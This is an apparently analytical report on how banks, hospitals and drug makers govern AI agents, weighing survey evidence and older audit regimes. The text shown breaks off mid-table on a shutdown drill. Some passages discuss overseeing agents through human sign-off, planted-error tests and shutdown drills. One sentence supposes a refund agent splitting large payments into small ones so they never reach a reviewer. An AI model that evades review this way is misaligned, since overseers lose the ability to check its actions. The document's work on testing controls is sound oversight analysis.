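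Sign-off is most practical when the decisions are rare and consequential. If only ten of the 2,000 daily refunds exceed $1,000, one employee can review them all in five hours, spending half an hour on each. The bank can let the agent pay the small refunds on its own, subject to a cap and random checks, and reserve human review for the large ones, where an error costs the most. It also has to watch for large payments that the agent splits into small ones, because those would never reach the reviewer.

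Sign-off also works better when the decision is reversible. Suppose the reviewer catches 60 of every 100 wrong large refunds, and the bank later discovers half of the other 40 and recovers the money. Twenty then cause a lasting loss. If the hospital's agent emails patients' diagnoses to the wrong people and a reviewer stops 60 of every 100 such messages, the other 40 all do permanent harm. A reviewer's misses matter most when a step is irreversible, which is also when a signature may seem most necessary. For such steps, the hospital needs software that blocks any email sending a diagnosis to an address outside the patient's record, with the reviewer as an additional check.

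A bank can improve a reviewer's chances of catching an agent's mistakes by changing what the reviewer sees and when. For a disputed $5,000 charge, the software could show the complaint and the transactions first, and reveal the agent's recommendation only after the reviewer has written down a decision. The reviewer would then have an independent opinion to defend. This is only a partial solution, because the physicians who had reached the right answer unaided still abandoned it about a third of the time when the model was wrong. But it would show how often reviewer and agent disagree, which an "approve" button can't. The FSB suggests recording these disagreements and using them to improve both the AI and the review. It also suggests judging reviewers on the quality of their decisions, though many offices would find it easier to count the cases they close.

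An examiner can test whether an approver reviewed the evidence by asking questions. The FDA Group advises drug makers to consider whether the person who approved a procedure could explain why it contains a particular requirement and confirm that someone had checked it against the regulation. Similarly, a bank examiner could pick ten large refunds from last month and ask the approver what evidence supported each one. An approver who read only the agent's summary will probably repeat it, while one who opened the transaction history should be able to find the evidence again in a few minutes.

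## Are regulated organizations better at governing AI in practice?

An examiner who questions an approver about ten refunds learns about only one bank. Finding out whether banks, drug makers and hospitals govern AI better than other organizations would require similar tests in many industries. Consultants and researchers have mostly asked executives to describe their own organizations instead, and the executives' answers conflict, particularly about banks.

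### Two surveys that disagree about banks

The consulting firm McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of about 500 organizations, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents work on AI governance or decide on AI investments. McKinsey used their answers to rate each organization's maturity on a four-level scale, from basic practices to a comprehensive program. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Financial services companies and technology, media and telecommunications companies scored higher than other industries, which McKinsey attributes to stronger risk management and better data.

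The accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 executives in ten industries in February and March 2026. Its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 22% were very confident they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026) reports that 18% of bankers were very confident, and that banks were more likely than any other industry to call their controls untested.

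Only 50 of the 950 executives were bankers, so 18% is nine people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share for all bank executives could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. Grant Thornton (2026) found shares within that range in professional services (29%) and in construction and real estate (13%). The survey therefore can't show whether bankers are more or less confident than executives elsewhere.

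McKinsey and Grant Thornton both sell advice on AI governance, so both benefit if executives think they need more of it. That may help explain why each found shortcomings in most industries, but not why McKinsey ranked financial services near the top while Grant Thornton found banks the most likely to have untested controls.

The two findings can both be true. McKinsey's scale rates organizations on the practices they have, while Grant Thornton asked for signs that those practices work. In Grant Thornton's survey, 62% of bankers said their boards had set policies or expectations for AI, compared with about half of all executives. A bank could easily have more policies, committees and risk staff than a retailer and still never have tested its controls on a faulty agent. Sociologists who study decoupling would expect this pattern, although a sample of 50 bankers is too small to establish it.

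### How the questions shape the answers

McKinsey's scale covers five areas: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls for agents. Banks have worked on risk management and data for decades because supervisors required it, so they should do well in those areas whether or not that work helps them oversee agents. If the overall score is a simple average, a bank that scores 3.5 on risk management and on data, 2 on strategy and on governance, and 1.5 on agent controls gets 2.5, while a retailer that scores 2.3 in all five areas gets 2.3. The bank ranks higher even though the retailer has better control of its agents.

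Grant Thornton's audit question has a different weakness, because it partly measures record-keeping. In its *Insurance insights* (2026), 24% of insurers were very confident that they could pass a review with their evidence in one place. Another 68% said they had controls but the evidence was scattered across teams and tools. An insurer with scattered evidence might stop a faulty agent within minutes and still need months to prove it to an auditor. Well-organized evidence also doesn't guarantee a fast response.

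Confidence also depended heavily on how far an organization had progressed with AI. Only 7% of executives whose organizations were still piloting AI were very confident of passing the audit, compared with 74% of those whose organizations had fully integrated it. Only one of the 50 bankers reported full integration. If three more had worked for fully integrated organizations instead of piloting ones, and had answered as others at that stage did, the expected share of very confident bankers would rise from 18% to 22%, the same as in the whole survey. The difference between banks and other organizations may therefore have little to do with how well banks govern the AI they use.

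Grant Thornton attributes the difference between 7% and 74% to building governance early, and describes the two groups as the same organizations at different stages. But it surveyed each organization only once, so it didn't track any of them between stages. Good governance may help companies integrate AI, but executives who have already put AI throughout their business may also find it harder to admit that they couldn't defend it to an auditor.

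The answers also depend on the respondent's job. In the full survey, 54% of chief operating officers worried about regulatory and compliance uncertainty around agents, compared with 20% of chief information and technology officers. That 34-point difference is much larger than the four-point difference between bankers and everyone else. If the bank respondents had included more operating officers and fewer technology officers, banks might have looked more worried for that reason alone.

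### What "untested" means to a banker

Bankers may also call more of their controls untested because they define testing more strictly. Suppose a bank and a software company each have ten controls on their agents. At each company, engineers have tried out six of them, and independent reviewers have tested three of those six. The banker reporting on these controls has worked with model validators for years and counts only the independent tests, so she reports seven untested controls. Her counterpart at the software company counts everything the engineers tried and reports four.

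If that is common, a bank's admission is a sign of the habit that supporters of the head-start view value, because a long history of inspection would have taught the banker what good evidence looks like. But a bank would give the same answer if it really had tested less, perhaps because it was waiting for its regulator to explain what to test. Grant Thornton suggests that many institutions may be waiting like this. The bankers it questioned answered before 17 April 2026, while SR 11-7 was still in force, so the exclusion of agents from SR 26-2 can't have caused their answers.

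Survey researchers can separate strict standards from poor performance by asking every respondent to rate the same invented company as well as their own employer. The invented company might be one whose engineers spent two days trying to trick a refund agent, wrote down the results and showed them to nobody outside the team. If bankers call the controls on that agent untested and software executives call them tested, the researchers can adjust for the difference in standards. They could also ask about facts that require less judgement, such as the date someone last shut down a working agent as a drill.

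Grant Thornton's question about plans for AI failures comes closer to this. In the full survey, 20% of executives said their organization had a tested plan. The share was 9% in construction and real estate and 7% in manufacturing, the lowest of any sector (Grant Thornton, 2026). Banks therefore did better than manufacturers, though they were the most likely to call their controls untested.

### Money and clear ownership

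Regulation can't easily explain why technology, media and telecommunications scored alongside finance in McKinsey's survey. Telecommunications companies need licences and broadcasters have rules to follow, but software companies have no equivalent of the bank examiner or the drug maker's quality unit. They do have many engineers who can build tests and monitoring themselves. If engineering skill is enough to put their industry at the top, it may also partly explain finance's score, since large banks employ thousands of programmers.

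A third survey, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), gives figures for eight sectors. KPMG, which also sells advice on AI, asked 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries and territories whether their organization had the capabilities and governance to manage AI's risks as it expanded. It also asked how much they planned to invest in AI over the next year:

| Sector | Say they have the governance to manage AI's risks | Average planned investment in AI |
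|---|---|---|
| Technology, media and telecommunications | 77% | $245 million |
| Industrial manufacturing and automotive | 67% | $180 million |
| Energy and natural resources | 63% | $188 million |
| Financial services | 61% | $172 million |
| Consumer and retail | 58% | $158 million |
| Healthcare | 56% | $121 million |
| Real estate and construction | 54% | $140 million |
| Life sciences | 53% | $166 million |

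By this measure, heavily regulated sectors have no advantage. Financial services ranked in the middle, and healthcare and life sciences ranked near the bottom. Together, these three sectors average 57%, compared with 64% for the other five. Even without technology, media and telecommunications, the others average about 60%.

Sectors that planned to spend more on AI generally rated their governance higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship). The four that planned to spend the most also gave the four highest ratings. Life sciences is the main exception, ranking fifth in planned spending but last in governance rating. Eight sectors are a very small sample, and the spending figures cover AI as a whole, not just its governance. But the pattern is consistent with McKinsey's finding that organizations that invested $25 million or more in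 responsible AI had significantly higher maturity scores.

Manufacturers' answers show that these self-ratings are weak evidence. In KPMG's survey, 67% of manufacturers agreed that they had the governance to manage AI's risks, making them the second most confident of the eight sectors. In Grant Thornton's survey, conducted in almost the same weeks, only 12% of manufacturers were confident of passing an audit, a lower share than among bankers. The two firms questioned different executives, and agreeing with a general statement about governance is much easier than promising auditors evidence within 90 days.

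The evidence on technology companies is also mixed. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) reports that 81% of technology companies were scaling agents across several business units or had fully integrated them, compared with 38% across all industries, and concludes that the technology companies' governance had not kept up. Among technology executives, 48% said governance or compliance barriers had contributed to disappointing results from AI, compared with 50% of bankers. If regulation were the main source of these barriers, the difference should be larger.

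McKinsey also found that clear ownership mattered. Organizations that made a specific group responsible for AI governance, such as a dedicated AI role or an internal audit and ethics team, averaged 2.6 on its scale, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable group. That difference is large, given that the average for all organizations rose by only 0.3 in a year. Any company can assign this responsibility without a regulator requiring it.

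### Why controlling for spending isn't enough

Banks could score higher on AI governance because more of them spend heavily on it, even if regulation has no effect. Suppose organizations that spend heavily on AI governance score 2.8 on McKinsey's scale and all others score 2.0, whatever their industry. If 60% of banks and 20% of retailers spend heavily, banks average 2.48 and retailers 2.16. Banks would appear to be better at governing AI, even though a bank and a retailer with the same budget would get the same score.

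Comparing only banks and retailers with similar budgets could also be a mistake, because it could hide an effect of regulation. A bank may spend heavily because examiners ask about its controls, and it may name an owner for each system because banks were expected to do so for their models under the 2011 guidance. Regulation would then improve governance through spending and ownership. An analyst who held spending constant would remove the part of the effect that comes from spending, and might wrongly conclude that regulation has no effect.

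The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to impose a duty wants to know its whole effect, including any spending it causes. An unregulated company that already plans to spend $25 million wants to know whether copying a bank's procedures would add anything. Neither could find out from a survey taken at a single point in time, because large companies have more money, more specialist staff and usually more regulators, so the effects of regulation can't be separated from those of size.

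A single survey also can't test absorptive capacity, the idea that earlier knowledge helps a firm learn, because the theory predicts faster improvement rather than a higher score at one point in time. The rise from 2.0 to 2.3 that McKinsey reported combines all industries, so it can't show whether some improved faster than others. Testing the theory would require following the same banks and retailers for several years and comparing how fast they improved from similar starting points.

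### What financial firms check, and what their regulators know

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers a single industry in more depth. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organizations between October 2025 and January 2026: 352 financial companies, 130 regulators and central banks, and 146 companies that sell AI to the industry. The centre had support from the British government and worked with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, so it had less commercial interest in the result than the consulting firms.

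Of the financial companies, 52% were at least piloting agents, but many lacked basic checks on their AI. Of the 263 that answered a question about monitoring their AI models for bias or discrimination, 65% did not do so. Half of the companies used methods for explaining a model's output, and the rest did not or weren't sure. The centre found that 79% of regulators considered such explanations important or critical to their work.

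These figures are worse than one would expect from an industry with decades of practice in checking models. But more than half of the companies were fintechs (younger, technology-based financial firms) rather than large banks, and 37% of all the companies had 50 or fewer employees. The most common uses of AI were also internal, such as automating processes and writing software. A firm that uses AI only to write code has less reason to test it for discrimination than one that uses it to approve loans. It would be more useful to know how many of the firms whose AI makes decisions about customers check it for bias.

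Traditional institutions were somewhat slower than fintechs to try agents: 24% were piloting them, compared with 33% of fintechs. But almost the same share had gone beyond piloting (23% of traditional institutions and 25% of fintechs). Compliance staff at the older institutions may stop weak projects before they reach a pilot, or old computer systems may make pilots harder to start. The companies' answers about adoption aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

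Companies may not agree on whether they are regulated. When the centre asked which rules applied to their use of AI, 65% said both AI-specific and financial rules did, and 58% said they faced no regulatory requirements on AI. Respondents could choose several answers, so at least 23% chose both of these answers. A company that operates in several countries might truthfully do so. Still, researchers comparing regulated and unregulated companies should look up which rules apply rather than rely on the companies' answers.

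The centre's findings weaken one argument that regulated organizations have a head start, namely that an outside regulator can demand proof from them. Only 24% of regulators collected data on how the industry was adopting AI, and 43% had no plans to begin within two years. Fewer collected data on AI model risk and governance (16%) or possible discrimination (5%). In advanced economies, 57% of regulators said limited expertise or resources hampered their monitoring of AI, compared with 75% in emerging and developing economies.

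Despite these numbers, banks may still face questions, because a regulator that collects no industry-wide data can still send an examiner into a particular bank. But without data from other banks for comparison, the examiner will find it harder to tell whether the answers are good. For example, a bank that reports 12 incidents with its refund agent might be careless or unusually honest. The findings are also weak evidence about American supervisors, since only two of the 130 regulators were from North America.

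The centre notes that companies took part in the survey voluntarily, that those more interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, and that nobody verified the answers. It also warns that the data can't establish causes.

### Hospitals under the same rules

US hospitals provide a better test of what regulation explains, because they face broadly the same federal rules and still differ greatly. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report the results of an annual survey by the American Hospital Association, which the federal government helps to fund. Predictive AI here means a model that sorts patients or gives them a risk score, such as the chance of returning to hospital within a month. In the table, the percentages for checks cover only hospitals that used such models:

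| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 66% | 71% |
| Checked accuracy for at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Checked accuracy for most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Checked for bias in at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Checked for bias in most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Checked performance after launch for at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |
| Checked performance after launch for most or all models | Not asked | 58% |

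The 2023 figures are mainly useful as a baseline. From 2023 to 2024, the share of hospitals that did any checking barely changed, but those that checked became more thorough, especially about bias. The rise in use of predictive models from 66% to 71% is less certain because the question changed. In 2023, hospitals chose from a list that included machine learning, other predictive models and neither. In 2024, they answered yes or no separately for each kind of model, and people often say yes more readily when asked about items one at a time. The survey first asked about checks after launch in 2024, so it can't show whether they became more common.

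The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had checked their hospital's models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked them for bias. Only about 3% said that nobody had checked any model for accuracy, so not knowing was the more common problem. If a model's risk scores were wrong, a hospital where the respondent didn't know would first have to find out whether anyone was responsible for checking them.

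Hospitals that belonged to a larger system were much more likely to check their models. In 2024, 76% of them had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figures were 62% and 31% for bias, and 62% and 38% for performance after launch. The gap in accuracy checks was smaller in 2023, when the figures were 66% and 44%. Both groups must obey the same federal privacy law, so being subject to it can't explain the difference.

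Money and expertise probably explain much of why some hospitals check their AI models and others don't. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota led a separate analysis of the 2023 survey, which is covered in the Fierce Healthcare article *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to check their models, as were those that built their own. The researchers suggested that building a model and checking one require similar skills. A small rural hospital that buys a finished product may have nobody who can do either.

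Part of the difference may come from the wording of the survey. The question was whether anyone had evaluated the models with data from "your hospital or health system", so if a system with 20 hospitals tests a model once at its head office, all 20 can answer yes. Testing once saves a lot of work and may be adequate when the hospitals have similar patients, but it can hide a local failure, as happened with the European drug maker's risk-rating tool.

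Nong also found that hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to check them than hospitals that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing. The researchers thought hospitals might wrongly believe that administrative uses are safer. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of AI-using hospitals that applied predictive models to billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share that applied them to scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. A missed cardiology appointment can harm a patient as badly as a wrong risk score, but the hospital may treat the booking agent as office software and check it less.

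Most hospitals also divide responsibility for evaluating models. In 2024, 74% said that more than one group or person was accountable, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to the three lines of defence in banking, but the resemblance is only partial, because each line in a bank has its own job and the survey counted only how many groups shared the task. If a committee, a department head, an executive and the IT staff are all accountable for the same model, each may assume that another has tested it. McKinsey's finding about clear ownership suggests that some of these hospitals would do better if fewer groups or people were accountable.

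The hospital survey covers models that produce scores, which are more like a bank's scorecard than an agent. A hospital that tests every risk score for accuracy has useful habits, but it may never have practised stopping software that books appointments by itself. KPMG's more recent figures cover agents, but they rely on executives' own assessments. In early 2026, 12% of healthcare executives said they were deploying agents and another 16% said they were scaling them across functions, while 56% thought they had the governance to manage AI's risks.

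### Drug makers

Drug makers are harder to pick out in these surveys. Grant Thornton's ten industries include neither drug makers nor hospitals, and KPMG groups drug makers under life sciences, a label that can cover very different businesses. Of the 200 life sciences executives the law firm White & Case (2026) surveyed in 2025, only 75 worked in human pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. The others worked for healthcare providers, medical device companies and animal health companies.

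KPMG's figure of 53% for life sciences, the lowest of the eight sectors, is the closest available number for drug makers, but it does not measure them separately. If it roughly describes them, it would count against the view that existing compliance infrastructure gives organizations a head start, because drug makers' quality units are the strictest internal check in the three industries.

A low rating could also mean that the review required before a system is used is working. Executives who must document that a system does what it should before they use it may hesitate to call their governance ready for AI, especially while Europe's rules on language models remain unsettled. KPMG's figures on agents only partly support this explanation. Life sciences had the smallest share of executives scaling agents across functions (8%), as one would expect if reviewers were holding projects back. But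 it also had the largest shares deploying agents (20%) and using them to coordinate work across several processes (14%).

### The comparison that is missing

None of these surveys tested a control. McKinsey asked about incidents, but only about 8% of organizations (roughly 40 of the 500) reported one, which is too few to compare industries. If regulated organizations had incidents half as often as others (4% against 8%), researchers would need about 550 organizations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, regulated organizations might look worse because they notice more of their incidents.

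Planted errors avoid this problem and require far fewer cases. If banks catch 80% of the harmful actions that testers plant and other companies catch 60%, about 80 planted actions in each group would probably reveal the difference, assuming each is an independent trial. But a company with a broken alarm will miss all of them, so testers would learn more from planting two at each of 40 companies than 40 at each of two.

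The companies would also have to be alike in most ways except their history of regulation. Refunds would allow such a comparison, because banks and online retailers both issue them, but retailers have never had to keep a model inventory or employ independent validators. Researchers could match a bank with a retailer that uses the same vendor's agent, sets the same payment limit and spends about the same on AI. They could plant the same wrongful refunds in test copies of both systems and compare the results. To measure the whole effect of regulation, including the spending it causes, they would repeat the test without matching the companies on AI spending.

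## Do audit and documentation duties produce control or paperwork?

No one has yet planted wrongful refunds at matched banks and retailers to test whether compliance duties lead to real control, so the best evidence comes from studies of older audit regimes. These include hospital inspections, reports on accounting controls and a New York City law that requires audits of hiring software. The studies didn't involve AI agents, but they measured things that surveys of executives can't, such as how many patients died and how many companies had disclosed a weakness before it led to errors in their accounts.

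### Hospitals with and without an inspector in the building

The Joint Commission inspects the hospitals it accredits without warning, once every 18 to 36 months. A hospital can't choose the week, so researchers can compare its patients in that week with its patients just before and after. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) makes this comparison at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 12 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions in inspection weeks.

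They also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes the shuffled dates produced. At major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was 0.38 points, about three times the overall gap.

Inspections therefore seem to have saved some lives, but probably not by improving the things inspectors look at. Hospital infections, for example, didn't fall significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suspected staff were more attentive while someone was watching, and that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left. Since hospitals are inspected for only one week in every 78 to 156, few patients benefit.

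A bank's refund reviewers may also catch more errors in the week an examiner visits. To learn how many they usually catch, the bank has to plant errors in ordinary weeks.

Researchers have found it harder to link accreditation itself to better results. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. They used 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over, covering 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for patients' illnesses and for hospitals' size, location and teaching status:

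| | Accredited | Inspected by a state agency |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues set a stricter threshold than usual for significance (P below 0.0125) because they were testing several outcomes at once. The difference in medical deaths (P = 0.03) did not meet that threshold, but the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings did. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

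The study compares two kinds of inspection, because state agencies inspected the comparison hospitals too, usually once a year. It has no group of hospitals without inspection, so it can't show that inspection is useless. A US health agency's summary of Lam and colleagues suggests that the two kinds may have become similar in their methods and effectiveness.

Pellegrini (2019) replied that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited 170 statistical studies, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. This tally gives weak and strong studies equal weight. The inspection-week result is also some evidence against his argument, since deaths fell while infections, which inspectors do care about, stayed about the same.

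A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. Some found fewer patient deaths at hospitals that followed accreditation standards closely, but good management may explain both the compliance and the fewer deaths. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* tracked hospitals' results over time and found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety after accreditation. It also reports a rise in hospital deaths, which the researchers couldn't explain.

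This evidence suggests fairly strongly that an inspector's presence has a small effect, but it is doubtful whether the certificate has any. The effect of a hospital's AI certification might be just as doubtful.

### Companies that certified weak controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 required companies and their auditors to attest every year to the effectiveness of internal controls over financial reporting. These controls are procedures meant to prevent or catch accounting errors, such as having a second person check large entries. A bank does something similar when it asks each AI agent's owner to attest once a year that the agent's controls work.

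*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts and whose controls were weak when they made the mistakes. Only 32.4% had reported a serious weakness at the time. The rest, and their auditors, had declared the controls effective, and the share that reported weaknesses fell over the years.

Rice and Weber acknowledge that the 32.4% figure may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a correction. Suppose 100 companies have weak controls and 60 report them. Of those 60, 50 fix the problem before it does any damage. The other ten, and the 40 that didn't report, later correct their accounts. A researcher who looks only at those 50 corrections will find that 20% of the companies had reported a weakness, although 60% of all the companies with weak controls had done so. The law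 may therefore work better than the 32.4% figure suggests, but investors got no warning in most of the cases where they needed one.

Incentives seem to partly explain why companies didn't report weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed their auditor or management, perhaps because newcomers had no earlier approvals to defend.

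Rice and Weber later worked with Biyu Wu to study companies that did give a warning. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes their study of 659 companies that corrected their accounts, 134 of which had reported weaknesses beforehand. Those 134 fared no better than the others, and usually worse. Early disclosure made shareholder lawsuits 5% to 10% more likely and a change of top management 15% to 26% more likely. It also raised the chance of enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission by about 6%. The researchers argue that this is because managers who have reported a weak control can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

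The analysis adjusted for the size and length of the misstatement, among other things, but the companies that spoke up may still have had worse problems. Even so, an executive who read the results would have little reason to be candid.

The refund agent's owner could face the same choice. She can attest that the controls are effective, or she can report that nobody has tested the agent against hidden instructions and wait three months for approval. If nobody checks attestations, the dishonest answer avoids the delay and does her no harm unless thieves find the flaw. The bank can change this by having someone outside her department test five of its 30 agents, chosen at random, every quarter. Each agent then has about a 52% chance of being tested within a year (1 − (5/6)⁴). The bank also has to treat owners who report a gap better than owners whose gaps the testers find.

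### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of certain AI hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use these tools to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check for racial and gender bias. They must also post the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The search took place only four months after enforcement began. More audits appeared later, and Gerchick (2025) had collected 44 public reports by November 2024.

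A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. A tool can meet that test if its score gets more weight than any other criterion. For example, a retailer needs an audit if it gives a résumé scorer's output 40% of the weight in its decision and the interview and references 30% each. Another retailer using the same scorer may not need one if it gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. Outsiders can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

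US banks have similar discretion over their controls for agents, but an examiner, unlike a student searching online, can demand to see how a bank uses an agent.

The published results also looked suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Lawyers and regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8.

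Employers may have had fair tools, or they may have published only favourable audits. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. As with the accounting rules, disclosing a bad result could be more expensive than hiding it. An employer that hid one could be fined up to $1,500 a day, but publishing it might help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

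The city's enforcement did little to change that calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so its reviewers worked without relevant procedures and expertise that the city already had.

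The comptroller's staff also tested how the city received complaints by calling its 311 hotline, and 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Enforcement depended on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. The test calls suggest that complaints may have failed to reach the department, so the lack of them was weak evidence that employers were behaving well.

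A bank that has recorded no incidents with its refund agent should test whether complaints reach anyone responsible for the agent. Staff can call in, posing as a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused.

### When promises lead to better compliance

The strongest evidence that formal commitments can change behaviour comes from pollution control. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. It examined under what conditions facilities that publicly committed to policing themselves went on to improve their practices and results.

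Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

One possible explanation for the findings on surveillance and threats is that a company's reasons for policing itself affect how hard it tries. A company that volunteers may believe in the goal, while one that acts to escape a penalty may do only enough to escape it. Regular inspections can keep the willing company from letting its efforts slip and assure it that competitors aren't saving money by cheating. The data are observational, however, so well-run facilities may also have been more likely to volunteer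 in the first place.

A lack of surveillance also helps explain the weaker regimes. New York's department waited for complaints, and companies that hid weak accounting controls were no more likely to be penalized than companies that disclosed them. In both cases, an organization could file a reassuring document, or none, and expect nobody to check the facts.

For AI agents, this suggests that a bank examiner should ask to see a shutdown drill as well as read the procedure. The examiner can reasonably give more freedom to a bank that started its drills voluntarily and has a good record. A bank that has repeatedly missed deadlines for fixing its controls is a poor candidate for self-certification.

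### Regulators who wanted less paperwork

Some regulators have concluded that their own rules led companies to document too much without thinking enough. The clearest example is the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). This non-binding guidance for medical device makers replaced a final version from September 2025. It covers software that companies use to make devices or manage quality, including AI tools, but not software inside the devices.

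Companies had been validating such software in great detail. Novak (2026), a consultant, says it was standard practice to take a screenshot of every step in every test, however trivial. ISPE, an industry body for pharmaceutical engineers, reports that validation sometimes cost twice as much as the basic system. It also reports that the FDA thought putting compliance first had hampered innovation and led to quality problems.

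Under the new guidance, the burden of validation should be "no more than necessary to address the risk". A manufacturer considers what would happen to the device if the software failed, and puts more effort into validating the functions that could make the device unsafe. It may use unscripted tests, in which testers explore the software without a fixed list of steps. It may also monitor the software continuously and rely partly on its suppliers' tests.

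This approach suits agents better than the old one. Suppose a device maker's agent sorts complaints about faulty pumps, and its test plan has 300 steps. If each step needs a screenshot that takes two minutes to capture and label, the screenshots take ten hours. In that time, a tester could make 60 ten-minute attempts to get the agent to file a dangerous fault as a minor one. The tester still has to record which attempts worked so that someone can repeat them after the next update.

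Less demanding guidance may not change much by itself. Novak points out that the FDA's earlier guidance already recommended matching validation to risk, but most organizations didn't do so, probably because they weren't sure which records would satisfy the agency. They kept taking screenshots for two decades. A quality manager who expects an inspector to ask for screenshots will keep taking them, whatever the guidance permits. The FDA also still punishes companies that skip essential review, and it sent Purolea a warning letter for doing so.

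SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 in response to a similar complaint, that banks and examiners had applied the older guidance too prescriptively. A yearly review of an unchanged, low-risk scorecard can easily amount to changing the date on last year's report. Under the new guidance, a bank can spend that time on a riskier system.

But guidance that banks can depart from without criticism may lose its force, and a bank can use that freedom to do nothing. Under SR 11-7, a risk manager who wanted to keep two validators could tell the finance department that examiners would object to cutting them. That argument is now weaker, and it was probably most useful at the banks that cared least about validation.

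Short and Toffel's findings lend some support to both the lighter guidance and active examiners, since follow-through was better without explicit threats and under heavy surveillance. Banks may use their new freedom well if examiners still visit often and ask for evidence that controls work. If examinations become lighter along with the guidance, the outcome is more likely to resemble the results from New York.

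### How to tell a control from its appearance

A bank or its examiner can test a control on an agent directly, as the comptroller's staff did with the hotline. Four tests are practical now, but people can game all of them, especially if bonuses or an examiner's rating depend on the results. *Null Compliance* cites air pollution studies in which companies and their outside auditors reported false data.

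Testers who plant known errors also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose they mix 50 wrongful refunds with 1,000 genuine ones, and the reviewers catch 45 of the 50, or 90% (95% confidence interval about 78% to 97%). If the reviewers also reject 200 of the genuine refunds, they are wrongly refusing a fifth of them.

This test can't measure how well reviewers catch errors that nobody thought to plant. The payments department can also make the test easier by choosing obvious errors, warning the reviewers or giving every invented customer a similar name. Internal auditors should therefore write the errors, base some of them on recent incidents elsewhere, and choose the week they are planted. Software has to block any planted refund that the reviewers approve, so that no money leaves the bank.

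A shutdown drill measures how long it takes to stop an agent, but the result depends heavily on when the clock starts. Suppose the following happens after testers insert a fault that produces 40 wrong refunds an hour:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent starts making wrong refunds |
| 9:50 | An alarm sounds |
| 10:20 | Staff reach the duty officer |
| 10:22 | The duty officer cancels the agent's credentials |
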